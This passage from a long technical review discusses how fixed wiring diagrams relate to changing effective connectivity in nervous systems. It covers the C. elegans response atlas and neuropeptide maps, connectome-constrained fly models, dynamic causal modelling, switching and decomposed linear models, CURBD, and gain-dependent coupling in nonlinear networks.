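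The atlas predicted correlations between neurons' spontaneous activity better than anatomy did, although it had not been fitted to them. Randi and colleagues recorded this activity in other worms. Synapse counts predicted the correlations poorly, and the simulation, which includes indirect routes, did somewhat better. The best predictions came from kernels that summarised the measured responses. Each kernel is a function of time that converts the stimulated neuron's activity into the responding neuron's activity. So some of what the atlas measures also holds for undisturbed activity, at least in worms held still.

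### Signals that bypass synapses

Neuropeptides can spread through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that share no synapse with the sender. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, and biologists already suspected that it communicates mainly through neuropeptides. When Randi and colleagues activated RID, many neurons responded, including three types (URX, ADL and AWB) for which the anatomical model predicted no response. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to them have two or three steps and depend on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worm connectomes. In *unc-31* mutants, their responses were weak or absent.

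A search for other cases found 53 pairs that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. This is probably also an undercount, because two neurons that communicate through both synapses and peptides would still be connected in the mutant. Signals travelled about as fast in the 53 pairs as in other connected pairs, some in under a second. In these pairs, neuropeptides act much like ordinary transmitters, unlike the peptide that makes the crab's LPG neuron oscillate.

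If signals of this kind are common, describing a worm's nervous system takes more than one wiring diagram. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped peptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They started with an earlier laboratory screen of which peptides activate which receptors, and kept the 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low concentrations. They then used gene-expression data to identify which neurons make each peptide and receptor. In their diagram, an edge runs from neuron j to neuron i if j makes a peptide, i has a matching receptor, and the peptide could plausibly travel between them.

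Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues tested how far peptides must travel by looking at 23 receptors that each respond to a single peptide. If peptides could pass only between neurons that touch, every neuron with one of these receptors would touch a neuron that makes its peptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors, at least one neuron did not. They therefore made two versions of the map. The first connects neurons only if their fibres run in the same bundle, and contains 34 per cent of all possible connections. The second connects any neurons with fibres in the same region of the body, and contains 44 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the synaptic network. In 1,522 pairs of neurons, a chemical synapse and a peptide connection run in the same direction, which is about 5 per cent of the peptide connections in the first version.

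*The multilayer connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) mapped the worm's monoamine signalling network. Relatively few neurons release monoamines, so this network has 2.4 per cent of possible edges and is about as sparse as the synaptic network.

These maps show which neurons could signal to which, but not how much peptide a neuron releases, when it does so, or what happens to the receiver. They are also static graphs, and most of their edges may be inactive at any given time. In the peptide map, every type of neuron in the pharynx, the worm's muscular feeding organ, gets at least 90 per cent of its incoming connections from outside the pharynx. But *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) divided the measured atlas into groups of strongly connected neurons and found that the pharynx formed a group of its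 own, as it does in the synaptic map. The peptide map and the atlas could both be right, because a peptide that makes a pharyngeal neuron more excitable over several minutes, without activating it, would hardly show up in a 30-second response.

Elsewhere in the head, Dvali and colleagues found that groups in the atlas did not match groups in the anatomy, and that the most connected neurons in one were mostly not the most connected in the other. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports Dvali's suggestion that anatomical hubs may be active only in certain internal states. But some mismatch would appear even if the worm's internal state never changed, because the atlas measures total influence while the anatomy shows direct connections. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) simulated the worm on one fixed connectome in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*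 and grouped neurons by how similarly they responded to stimulation. The crawling circuits fell largely into distinct groups, while the sensory circuits were spread across several.

### Models that succeed with fixed wiring

The same group at Princeton that produced the atlas later found a model that fits it much better. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used a noisy linear system, which in its simplest form is

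x(t+1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

where x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t and u(t) is the laser stimulus. The entry W_ij can differ from zero only if the connectome contains a synapse from j to i. Within that limit, they chose the weights to fit recordings from worms whose neurons had been stimulated.

They then activated each neuron in the model and compared the predicted responses with those measured in worms that had not been used to fit it. The model predicted individual neurons' responses 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements predicted each other. It also predicted responses between neurons that share no synapse, by passing the signal through intermediate neurons. Shuffling the connectome while keeping the same number of connections made the predictions much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve them.

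This is good evidence that the synaptic map affects how signals spread, and it shows that the earlier disagreement came partly from how Randi and colleagues turned anatomy into predictions. The two scores are not directly comparable, though, because R² measures the error in raw response sizes, while the 92 per cent is relative to a limit set by how consistent the responses are. If responses vary a lot between worms, a model can come close to that limit and still leave much of any single response unexplained. The model also has one fixed W, so it treats variation due to a worm's internal state as noise.

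The result also does not show that peptides are unimportant, because a model restricted to synaptic routes might reproduce a peptide signal by strengthening a chain of synapses between the same two neurons. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may matter a great deal for an individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total. Evidence from the *unc-31* mutants supports this for the neuron RID.

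*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) made its predictions for the fruit fly without using any recordings of neural activity. It modelled the part of the brain that detects visual motion as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. Synapse counts set the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, and gene expression set the signs. Neurons of one type shared the same properties, so only 734 parameters had to be found, compared with more than a million without the connectome. The parameters were a time constant and resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types.

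To find these numbers, they trained 50 versions of the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion in video clips, then compared the ten that did best with results from 26 experimental studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the best network was correct for 30. The networks also predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones, while the neurons that feed into them do not detect motion.

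Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the model to test what its predictions depended on. With the connectome in place but all 734 numbers set at random, the network still predicted the preferences for brightening or dimming well, but predicted the detection of motion poorly. Training on the task with only the connections between cell types, and not between individual cells, also gave poor predictions. Because the model needed both the wiring and the task, its success supports the claim that the connectome predicts activity once we know what the circuit is for, which is slightly different from predicting activity with the connectome alone. Many circuits have no single known task, and a modulator could change the task of a circuit that does.

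### One connectome, several solutions

The 50 fly networks had the same wiring and the same task, but they fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a neuron that detects upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and showed no preference in the third. The upward group had a slightly lower average error on the task (5.297) than the downward group (5.316) and the third group (5.357).

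The upward and downward groups differed in two cell types that inhibit T4, Mi4 and Mi9. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming. Networks in the downward group had these preferences reversed. An experimenter who had measured only T4c could therefore discard the networks with the wrong direction, and the remaining networks would also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

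Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this situation. One simulated network, the teacher, stands for a real brain whose connectome is known. A second network, the student, has the same connections but starts with different properties for its individual neurons. A simple model of such a neuron is

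r_i = g_i φ(Σ_j W_ij r_j + b_i)

where r_i is the neuron's activity, g_i is its gain, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and W_ij is the connection from neuron j. The bias b_i sets how easily the neuron becomes active. The student has the teacher's W but not its gains or biases. During training, the student's gains and biases change until it reproduces the activity of a few recorded teacher neurons. The test is whether it then also matches the neurons that nobody recorded.

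*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* presents a theory and reports that a connectome often does not determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

The four-unit network from earlier shows how this can work. X feeds A and B, which feed Y with weights of 2 and −2. Suppose we know these weights but not the gains of A and B, and we can record only A and Y. When X rises by 1, A rises by 0.8 and Y by 0.6. A's gain must be 0.8, so A contributes 1.6 to Y. B must then contribute −1, so its gain is 0.5. The wiring diagram lets us work out the gain of a neuron we never recorded, which we couldn't do from the same two measurements alone.

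In a large network, the number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on how many neurons there are. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found this in several simulated networks, including two based on fly connectomes: a larval circuit for movement and the adult circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. A model trained on the recordings without the connectome could not infer the activity of unrecorded neurons. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first.

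In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose combining the connectome with experiments on living flies to estimate how strongly neurons throughout the fly brain actually affect each other.

The gains in this theory are unknown but constant. If a neuromodulator lowered B's gain from 0.5 to 0.2, Y would rise by 1.2 instead of 0.6, and a student fitted to the earlier recordings would predict the wrong response. An experimenter could find the new gain with another pair of measurements, but would need to know that the state had changed.

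### Unknown values and changing ones

*Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), lists much that a wiring diagram leaves out, including the working strength of synapses, electrical connections, the excitability of cells and the state of neuromodulators. Some of these omissions are only gaps in knowledge. Much of the disagreement between the worm's anatomy and the atlas would exist even if the worm's chemistry never changed. Researchers could in principle measure the sign of a synapse that was wrongly inferred from gene-expression data, a missing peptide link from RID to URX, and the unknown strength of a single synapse in the fly's visual system. With these added, the diagram would still be a static graph.

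Variation between repeated measurements is harder to fit into such a graph. In most pairs in the worm atlas, the downstream neuron responded to some stimulations but not others, and the size, timing and even sign of its response varied, partly because the laser did not always activate the stimulated neuron equally. Randi and colleagues allowed for this by calculating a separate kernel for each stimulation that produced a response, but for many pairs the kernels still differed. Kernels from the same pair were nevertheless more alike than kernels from different pairs, so the atlas can describe a typical connection for each pair.

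The proposed causes of the variation are neuromodulation, learning and differences between worms. Only some of these involve changing state. If one worm has a stronger synapse than another, each could still have its own fixed graph, and the variation would come from pooling the two. Evidence of changing connections would be a pair of neurons that responds differently at different times in the same worm, by more than measurement noise would produce. When free to crawl, the engineered worms moved at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so the atlas may not include states that occur in healthy worms.

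Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, looked for changes within individual worms as they crawled freely. They recorded 14 worms for 16 minutes each, with about 143 head neurons per worm. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicted its activity from the worm's recent speed, head bending and feeding. The activity of about 83 neurons per worm was reliably related to at least one of these behaviours. They then fitted separate models to the first and second halves of the recording and tested whether the two models differed.

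About 31 per cent of the neurons that encoded behaviour changed how they did so, which comes to roughly 26 of the 143 neurons recorded in each worm. In a second strain, 24 per cent did. Some neurons began or stopped encoding a behaviour, while others switched from encoding one behaviour to encoding another. In many recordings, a large number of neurons changed at the same moment. Neurons that changed together were more likely to share a connection, especially an electrical one.

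Atanas and colleagues also provoked such a change by heating the area around the worm's head by 10°C for one second. Worms then fed less and reversed more for several minutes. At the moment of heating, 35 per cent of the neurons that encoded behaviour changed their encoding. Before the heating, four types of neuron (MC, M3, M4 and AIN) had bursts of activity when the worm fed. Afterwards they still had the bursts, but the worm did not feed.

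This could happen without a broken connection between the four neurons and feeding. Two other neurons, MI and M1, became more active after the heat, and Atanas and colleagues suggest that they inhibit feeding. If so, the four neurons might promote feeding as strongly as before, but against more inhibition, with every connection unchanged. Encoding is a correlation between a neuron's activity and behaviour, and it may arise because the neuron receives information about a movement that other neurons caused. The worm results therefore show that the relation between neurons and behaviour changes within minutes. Testing whether the influence of one neuron on another also changes would require stimulating the first neuron before and after the heat.

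Experiments on other animals compare states more directly. Lim, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations*, placed zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved the scenery. The fish temporarily gave up swimming and needed to see more motion before they swam again. Cell-by-cell imaging of the whole brain showed changes at every stage between seeing and swimming. Neurons responded less to visual motion, inhibition of movement increased, and preparation for movement slowed. The neurons that add up visual motion over time changed the most, losing the accumulated total much faster.

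Calcium in astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell, rose as the fish struggled and tracked the changes in neurons' responses. Lim and colleagues found that astrocyte activity was both necessary and sufficient to produce these changes. A map of connections between neurons would omit these cells. Adding them would supply the missing cause, but a model of the neurons alone would need different parameter values in the two states. For example, Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model gives each cell type a single time constant, but a circuit that retains past input for less time in one state than another might need two. However, the zebrafish experiments measured neurons' responses to a visual stimulus, not the influence between each pair of neurons.

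*Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia* measures influence, but only along one pathway in mice. The researchers activated neurons in the visual cortex with two-second pulses of light, about 180 times a session, and recorded the response in a frontal area while the mice were awake or asleep. They also manipulated the activity of dopamine neurons. An earlier study using this method found that the frontal response depends on brain state. An unknown but constant synaptic strength cannot explain this difference, because the same pathway in the same animal receives the same stimulus in each state.

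Leifer told The Transmitter about a similar plan for the worm, which is to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how the signalling changes. Doing this for every pair of neurons would take a lot of work, since the existing atlas pooled data from 113 worms to cover two-thirds of the pairs in the head. Recordings of ongoing activity are easier to collect. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* presents one method intended to estimate changing connections from such recordings, without stimulating each neuron in turn.

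## Estimating changing connectivity from neural recordings

Suppose a researcher records ten brain regions and wants to know every effective connection at every moment. This requires a ten-by-ten matrix with 100 entries for each time step, but each step supplies only ten new measurements, so many different matrices would fit equally well. The researcher can't calculate the right matrix directly because nobody knows the equations of a brain. Any method that estimates changing connections from recordings therefore has to restrict how they may change.

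### Connections that depend on the task

In dynamic causal modelling, connections change only when the experimenter changes something. Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced the method in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003), mainly for functional MRI. It uses the equation

dx/dt = (A + Σ_j u_j B_j) x + C u

where x lists the activity of each region and u lists the experimental conditions, such as whether a stimulus is on the screen. A contains the baseline connections. B_j gives the amount that condition j adds to or subtracts from each connection, and C gives the strength with which each condition drives each region directly. The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian, so every combination of conditions has its own graph of effective connections. The equation is "bilinear" because it multiplies inputs by activities.

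In a two-region example, moving dots drive region 1, and attention strengthens the connection from region 1 to region 2:

dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + 0.5u₁

dx₂/dt = (0.2 + 0.4u₂)x₁ − 0.5x₂

The input u₁ is 1 while the dots are visible, and u₂ is 1 while the person attends to them. The −0.5 terms make activity decay, which prevents runaway excitation. A sets the coupling from region 1 to region 2 at 0.2, and B adds 0.4 during attention, for a total of 0.6. While the dots are visible, x₁ settles at 1. Region 2 settles where its input balances its decay, at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without attention and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 with it, so attention triples its response to the same activity in region 1.

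Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which peaks five or six seconds after the neural activity that causes it. Dynamic causal modelling therefore includes a second set of equations that convert activity into the expected scanner signal. The researcher chooses which connections may differ from zero, and the fitting procedure moves each one away from zero only as far as the data justify. The researcher then compares rival models using a score that rises with accuracy and falls with complexity.

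Anatomy can also guide the estimates. *Linking structural and effective brain connectivity* (Sokolov, Zeidman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of four regions. The best model in that study allowed effective connections to be further from zero where the white-matter connections were stronger. A strong white-matter connection therefore makes a strong effective connection more plausible but does not fix its value.

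In a well-known experiment on attention, volunteers in a scanner watched white dots that were either still or moving, and in some of the moving trials they had to attend to the dots' speed. V5, a visual area sensitive to motion, responded more when they did. Zeidman, Friston and Parr (2023), in *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)*, used one participant's data to compare two models of this effect. Attention strengthened the connection to V5 from the primary visual cortex (V1) in the first model, and from the superior parietal cortex, which is higher in the visual hierarchy, in the second. The data strongly favoured the first model, in which motion raised the V1-to-V5 connection by 0.52 hertz and attention raised it by a further 0.17 hertz.

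The method can also detect a change within a region. *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) analyses an experiment in which people judged the meaning of words or pictures. In the model, the type of stimulus could change only each region's inhibition of itself, which sets how strongly the region responds to input. In one participant, self-inhibition in part of the left frontal lobe was 0.17 hertz for pictures and 4.40 for words. Activity there would take about four seconds to halve during pictures and 0.16 seconds during words. The same input would therefore have a much longer effect during pictures, even though the connections between regions had the same strengths in both conditions. The model explained only 19 per cent of the variance in this participant's recordings, partly because it left out the rest periods and the control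 task.

This basic version is deterministic, so the experimental inputs account for all the neural activity in the model. A participant's attention may wander during a trial labelled "attention", but the model keeps the same connections until the label changes. The usual fitting procedure also tends to give error bars that are too narrow. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) presents an alternative based on random sampling but keeps the bilinear equation.

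### Connections that depend on another region

The bilinear equation treats attention as an input from outside the brain, although some activity inside the brain must produce its effect. A nonlinear version of the method adds a term for this:

dx/dt = (A + Σ_j u_j B_j + Σ_k x_k D_k) x + C u

D_k specifies how much activity in region k changes each connection between other regions. In the two-region example, we could replace the attention label with the activity of a third region, x₃, making the coupling 0.2 + 0.4x₃. The coupling is 0.2 when region 3 is silent, 0.4 when x₃ is 0.5, and 0.6 when x₃ is 1. It can now vary within a single trial.

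In *Attentional modulation of effective connectivity from V2 to V5/MT in humans*, Friston and Büchel had already proposed that parietal regions direct attention to motion by changing the connection from V2 to V5. Stephan, Kasper and colleagues (2008) tested a similar idea with the new nonlinear equation in *Nonlinear Dynamic Causal Models for fMRI*. A model in which parietal activity gated the connection from V1 to V5 explained the data better than bilinear models did.

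A, B, C and D are constant, so fixed parameters can produce changing connections. But D describes how one region affects the connection between two others, which a static weight graph cannot represent because its edges join only pairs of units.

The parietal cortex example also shows how much the answer depends on which models a researcher compares. The bilinear model with a direct connection from parietal cortex to V5 lost to another bilinear model, but neither model allowed parietal cortex to gate the connection from V1. *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018) objects that adding models to the comparison can change the causal conclusion arbitrarily. This is not enough reason to dismiss the method, since ruling out a specific alternative is still useful. But how far the winning model's connections can be trusted depends on which alternatives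 it was compared with.

### Unrecorded regions that look like changed connections

Suppose region 2's response triples with attention, as in the example. A stronger connection from region 1 would explain this, but so would each of the other changes in the table. The numbers in the table are the levels at which region 2 settles.

| What attention does | Dots, no attention | Dots and attention | Attention, no dots | Direct stimulation of region 1, with attention |
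|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the coupling from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Adds an input of 0.4 to region 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Slows region 2's decay from 0.5 to 0.17 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Lets an unrecorded region respond to the dots and add 0.4 to region 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

An experimenter can rule out the added input by asking people to attend while no dots are visible. This is one reason to vary the stimulus and the task independently, as Zeidman and colleagues recommend in their guide. With slower decay, region 2 approaches its new level with a time constant of six seconds instead of two. That difference in timing is harder to see in a scanner that measures blood and takes several seconds per image.

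The unrecorded region gives the same results as a stronger connection in all three conditions without direct stimulation. More trials would not help. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to excite region 1 without showing the dots. If attention has strengthened the connection, region 2 will respond three times as strongly as before, and if the extra input came from a region that responds to the dots, it will not. (I assume that the stimulation reaches only region 1.)

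If the unrecorded region received its input from region 1, even this experiment could not show whether the direct connection had changed. The total influence of region 1 on region 2 would really have tripled, but through an indirect route. *Connectivity analysis is essential to understand neurological disorders* (2010) describes a case where this distinction matters. In healthy adults, attention to their own finger movements strengthened the estimated connection from the prefrontal cortex to two areas that help to plan movement, but in people with Parkinson's disease it did not. This difference could lie in the direct connections between these areas of cortex, or anywhere in the loops that link them through deeper parts of the brain. To locate it, a researcher would have to record or silence the intermediate regions.

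Leaving out a common source can also make a Granger test find a false connection, as in the four-unit network. In *A comparative study of the robustness of frequency–domain connectivity measures* (2017), a simulated source drove two others that had no link between them. False connections were no more frequent than between independent signals when the analysis included the common source, but two Granger-type measures found many more when the analysis left it out. The error rate then rose with the length of the recording, because a longer recording makes the misleading dependence easier to detect.

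A change in the common source can then look like a change in the connection. In the four-unit network, if X reaches A slightly before B and has the same variance as A's noise, a line that predicts B from A's recent past will have a slope of 0.5. If arousal triples the variance of X, the slope rises to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, although A still has no influence on B.

Some statistical methods can identify dependences that may be due to a hidden cause. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that these methods do not recover the hidden process, and recommends adding it to the model as an unobserved variable. This can remove a false connection, but the researcher must make assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves.

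### Switching between linear models

Dynamic causal modelling works best when the researcher knows when the conditions change. An animal's internal state often changes without any external label. A switching linear model infers the states from the recordings:

x_t = F_s(t) x_(t−1)

Here s(t) is the index of the state at time t, and each state has its own matrix F. Fitting the model estimates both the matrices and the times at which the system switches between states. If a 12-minute recording with 2,000 time points contained four states, about 500 points would be available to estimate each matrix. This solves the shortage of data, provided the connections stay constant within each state.

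Researchers have fitted switching models to worm recordings, and the inferred states agreed well with behaviours such as crawling forwards and backwards. But these models assume that the whole network changes at once and abruptly. If the coupling in the two-region example rose gradually from 0.2 to 0.6, a model with two states would show a sudden jump. Independent processes also multiply the number of states. Four behaviours at two oxygen levels could require eight matrices, even if oxygen had the same effect during every behaviour.

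An unrecorded input can cause errors in switching models too. If arousal tripled the variance of X, a switching model could correctly separate the two levels of arousal into two states but wrongly infer that the connection from A to B differs between them. Activating A directly in each state would reveal the error, because B would not respond in either.

### Mixing a few reusable patterns

Decomposed linear dynamical systems, or dLDS, allow several processes to change independently. Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025) applied the method to worms in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. The model has three parts:

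y_t = D x_t

x_t = F_t x_(t−1)

F_t = Σ_m c_mt f_m

The vector y_t holds the recorded activity of the neurons. The model summarises it with a smaller set of variables, x_t, and each column of D shows which neurons take part in one of these variables. Each f_m is a fixed pattern of interactions among the variables, and the coefficient c_mt sets how much of that pattern the model uses at time t. In the two-region example, one pattern could contain the decay of each region and another the connection from region 1 to region 2. Raising the second coefficient from 0.2 to 0.6 in small steps would gradually strengthen the connection without requiring a new matrix for each step.

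The fitting procedure first holds the patterns and D fixed and estimates x_t and c_mt, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. It then adjusts the patterns and D to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

Mudrik and colleagues had earlier tested the method on simulations with known equations, including the Duffing oscillator, which resembles a spring whose stiffness depends on how far it has stretched. The method separated the linear part of the motion from the nonlinear part. The oscillator's equations never change, but a linear description of it has to change with the spring's position. Changing coefficients can therefore come from a fixed nonlinear system, the same ambiguity Aertsen and colleagues noticed in recordings of two neurons.

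### Changing connections in the worm

Yezerets and colleagues used existing recordings of about 100 neurons in each of 12 immobilised worms. Only about 40 of the signals from each worm were matched to a named neuron. Five worms spent 18 minutes in air with 21 per cent oxygen. The other seven spent six minutes at 21 per cent, then six minutes in which the level alternated between 4 and 21 per cent every 30 seconds.

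For each worm, they fitted a model with ten variables and ten patterns, which reconstructed the activity with an R² between 0.70 and 0.86. They also fitted one set of 70 patterns shared across the seven worms exposed to changing oxygen, with a separate D for each worm, and the R² was between 0.75 and 0.87.

These fits are good, but they measure how well ten variables summarise about 100 signals. The procedure estimates those variables from the same activity it reconstructs, so a high R² does not show that the changing connections are correct. The dynamics are also very flexible, because applying ten patterns to the previous state gives ten vectors in a ten-dimensional space, and some mixture of them can nearly always reach the next state exactly. Only the penalties limit which mixture the procedure chooses. Predicting activity that was not used to fit the model would be a stronger test.

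Yezerets and colleagues mapped the connections between neurons at one moment by freezing the coefficients and calculating D F_t Dᵀ. This converts the neurons' activity into the model's variables, applies the interactions, and converts the result back. They describe the map as directional but also say it captures the frozen system's correlations. It is closer to directed functional connectivity than to effective connectivity as defined here, because nobody intervened on a neuron.

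The clearest result concerns BAG, a pair of neurons that detect low oxygen. When oxygen first fell, BAG had a large burst of activity and strong estimated connections to sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. Later falls produced smaller bursts, and BAG's estimated connections shifted towards VB and DB, motor neurons that may sense the worm's own movement. Yezerets and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which the worm changes both the strength of the oxygen signal and where it goes.

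By contrast, the estimated connections of the interneuron AVFR followed the cycle of forward and backward crawling for most of the recording, but changed sign for short periods when oxygen was low. Yezerets and colleagues suggest that interneurons like AVFR relay signals for different circuits at different times, sometimes without an obvious change in their own activity. An experimenter who measured only such a neuron's activity level would then miss the switch between circuits.

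I find the adaptation result plausible, but the model has no separate term for input from outside the worm. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1, half of it normally persists to the next time step, and a fall in oxygen adds 0.3. Its next activity is 0.8. A model without an input term can fit this only by raising the persistence from 0.5 to 0.8. A change in oxygen can therefore appear as a change in connections, and we would expect this to happen first in BAG.

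Low oxygen occurred only in the second half of each recording, so its effects are also hard to separate from other changes over time. A classifier could tell the two halves apart from the model's coefficients in all seven worms exposed to low oxygen, but also in four of the five whose oxygen never changed, so something besides oxygen was changing the coefficients. The worms could not move, and researchers had inferred their intended behaviour from the activity of key neurons, which makes the links to behaviour less independent than they seem.

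Most of the estimated connections matched neither the worm's synaptic map nor its atlas of measured responses. Yezerets and colleagues suggest that some may reflect indirect signals, or neurons that respond only when two others are active together. Neither map would show connections of the second kind. But if an unrecorded source drives many neurons at once, the model can put them in the same column of D, and they will tend to have similar estimated connections whether or not they influence each other.

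Yezerets and colleagues call for experiments that perturb the neurons. One could activate BAG with the same pulse of light during the first and later periods of low oxygen, and record VB and DB. If BAG's influence has shifted towards VB and DB, they should respond more strongly in the later periods. The light would have to produce the same activity in BAG each time, or a change in BAG's own sensitivity could be mistaken for a change in its connections.

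### Reading the currents between regions

Current-based decomposition, or CURBD, starts from a different question: how much of a region's input comes from each of the others? Perich, Arlt and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring brain-wide interactions using data-constrained recurrent neural network models*, introduced the approach. A researcher builds a recurrent network, meaning one whose units feed back on each other, with one unit for each recorded neuron. Training adjusts the weights until each unit's activity follows that of its neuron. A simple form of the network is

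τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j) + h_i(t)

where J_ij is the trained weight from unit j to unit i, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, τ sets the speed of the response, and h_i is any external input. The researcher then divides the sum by region. The current from region R into neuron i is the sum of J_ij φ(x_j) over the units j that belong to R.

For example, a neuron in region 2 might receive a total current of 0.5, with 0.9 from region 1 and −0.4 from within region 2. A minute later the total might still be 0.5, but with 0.3 from region 1 and 0.2 from within region 2. The neuron's activity would look the same both times, but the decomposition would show that the sources of its current had changed.

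The weights J stay fixed after training, so the current from region 1 can triple simply because region 1 has become more active. A larger current therefore does not imply a stronger connection. In the two-region example, by contrast, attention tripled the effect of the same activity. To see whether an effective connection has changed in the fitted network, we would need the derivative of the current with respect to the sending unit's state, J_ij φ′(x_j), which depends on the slope of φ at that state.

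The division into currents also depends on whether training has found the right weights. If regions 1 and 3 always have the same activity, a weight of 0.5 from region 1 and 0 from region 3 gives the same total as 0 and 0.5, so the recordings can't distinguish them. Real regions are rarely so similar, but strong correlations still leave some ambiguity. Anatomy can reduce it by ruling out some connections, much as a connectome helped Beiran and Litwin-Kumar infer the activity of unrecorded neurons.

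An unrecorded region adds to the problem because its neurons have no units in the network. Unless h_i correctly represents the input from that region, training has to reproduce the region's effects with currents from recorded regions. If the unrecorded region becomes more active in one state, the network may show a larger current between two recorded regions that have no connection in the brain.

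Experimenters could test a fitted network by silencing region 1 in both the network and the animal. In the network, this removes the current from region 1, and the effects spread through all the other units. If region 2 changes by the predicted amount in the animal, that is strong evidence for the estimated current. If region 2 barely changes, its input probably came from elsewhere, even if the network closely matched the original recordings.

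## Gain and gating: how one weight matrix acts as many

In any network whose units respond nonlinearly, the effective connections depend on the slopes of the units' response curves. This includes the networks that CURBD fits and the feed-forward layers of a language model.

### Weight times gain

Suppose unit i adds up its inputs and passes the total, h_i, through a fixed function φ:

r_i = φ(h_i), where h_i = Σ_j W_ij r_j + b_i

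If unit j's activity r_j rises by a small amount and everything else stays the same, h_i rises by W_ij times that amount. Unit i's output then changes by the slope of φ at h_i times the change in h_i. The effective coupling from j to i is therefore

∂r_i/∂r_j = φ′(h_i) × W_ij

The weight W_ij is fixed, but the gain φ′(h_i) depends on where the total input places unit i on its response curve. *Global organization of neuronal activity only requires unstructured local connectivity* (Dahmen, Layer and colleagues, 2022) defines effective connectivity as the product of this gain and the synaptic weight. Wakhloo and Mizera's V_ij is the same product with a filter for the synapse's time course.

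Other work uses the gain of the sending unit. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, write the coupling as λ_i(1 − r_j²)W_ij, where λ_i sets how quickly unit i responds and 1 − r_j² is the gain of unit j. The sender-gain and receiver-gain versions differ only in how they define a unit's state. A signal passes through the weight and then the receiver's response curve if the state is the unit's output, or through the sender's response curve and then the weight if the state is the unit's summed input. In both versions, the gain of every intermediate unit on a longer route appears once.

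An ordinary constant input is enough to change the gain. Let W_ij be 0.8 and let φ be tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When unit i's total input is 0, its gain is 1 and the coupling is 0.8. Adding a constant input of 1 from elsewhere lowers the gain to 0.42 and the coupling to 0.34, and a constant input of 2 lowers the coupling to 0.06. The coupling falls because the added input moves unit i to a flatter part of its curve, without any signal multiplying the connection from j to i.

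In the linear two-region example, an added input and a stronger coupling were competing explanations for the effect of attention, but when a region responds nonlinearly, an added input can itself strengthen or weaken the coupling.

### Small shifts in input across a whole network

Dahmen and colleagues simulated a recurrent network of 2,000 units with a 10 per cent connection probability. They ran it twice with the same wiring and input fluctuations, but with slightly different average inputs to each unit. Between the two runs, the average inputs correlated at 0.90 and the units' firing rates at 0.81, but the covariances between pairs of units, which measure how far their activities rise and fall together, correlated at only 0.40.

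The covariances changed more than the rates partly because some units were active in one run and silent in the other. A silent unit has a gain of zero, so it blocks every route that passes through it. Smaller changes in gain also multiply along a route, so if five successive units each lose 10 per cent of their gain, the route loses 41 per cent of its strength. In the simulations, covariances were most sensitive to changes in firing rate when effective connections were strong enough for long routes to matter.

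Dahmen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the motor cortex of monkeys performing a reaching task. They compared two periods in which the monkey sat still, one before a cue and one after the cue had given it part of the instructions. In one session with 106 neurons, the correlation between the two periods was 0.69 for firing rates and 0.40 for covariances. The covariance changed sign in 45 per cent of neuron pairs. Some of this was noise, since covariances from two samples of the same period had a correlation of only about 0.8, but for samples from different periods the correlation fell to about 0.5.

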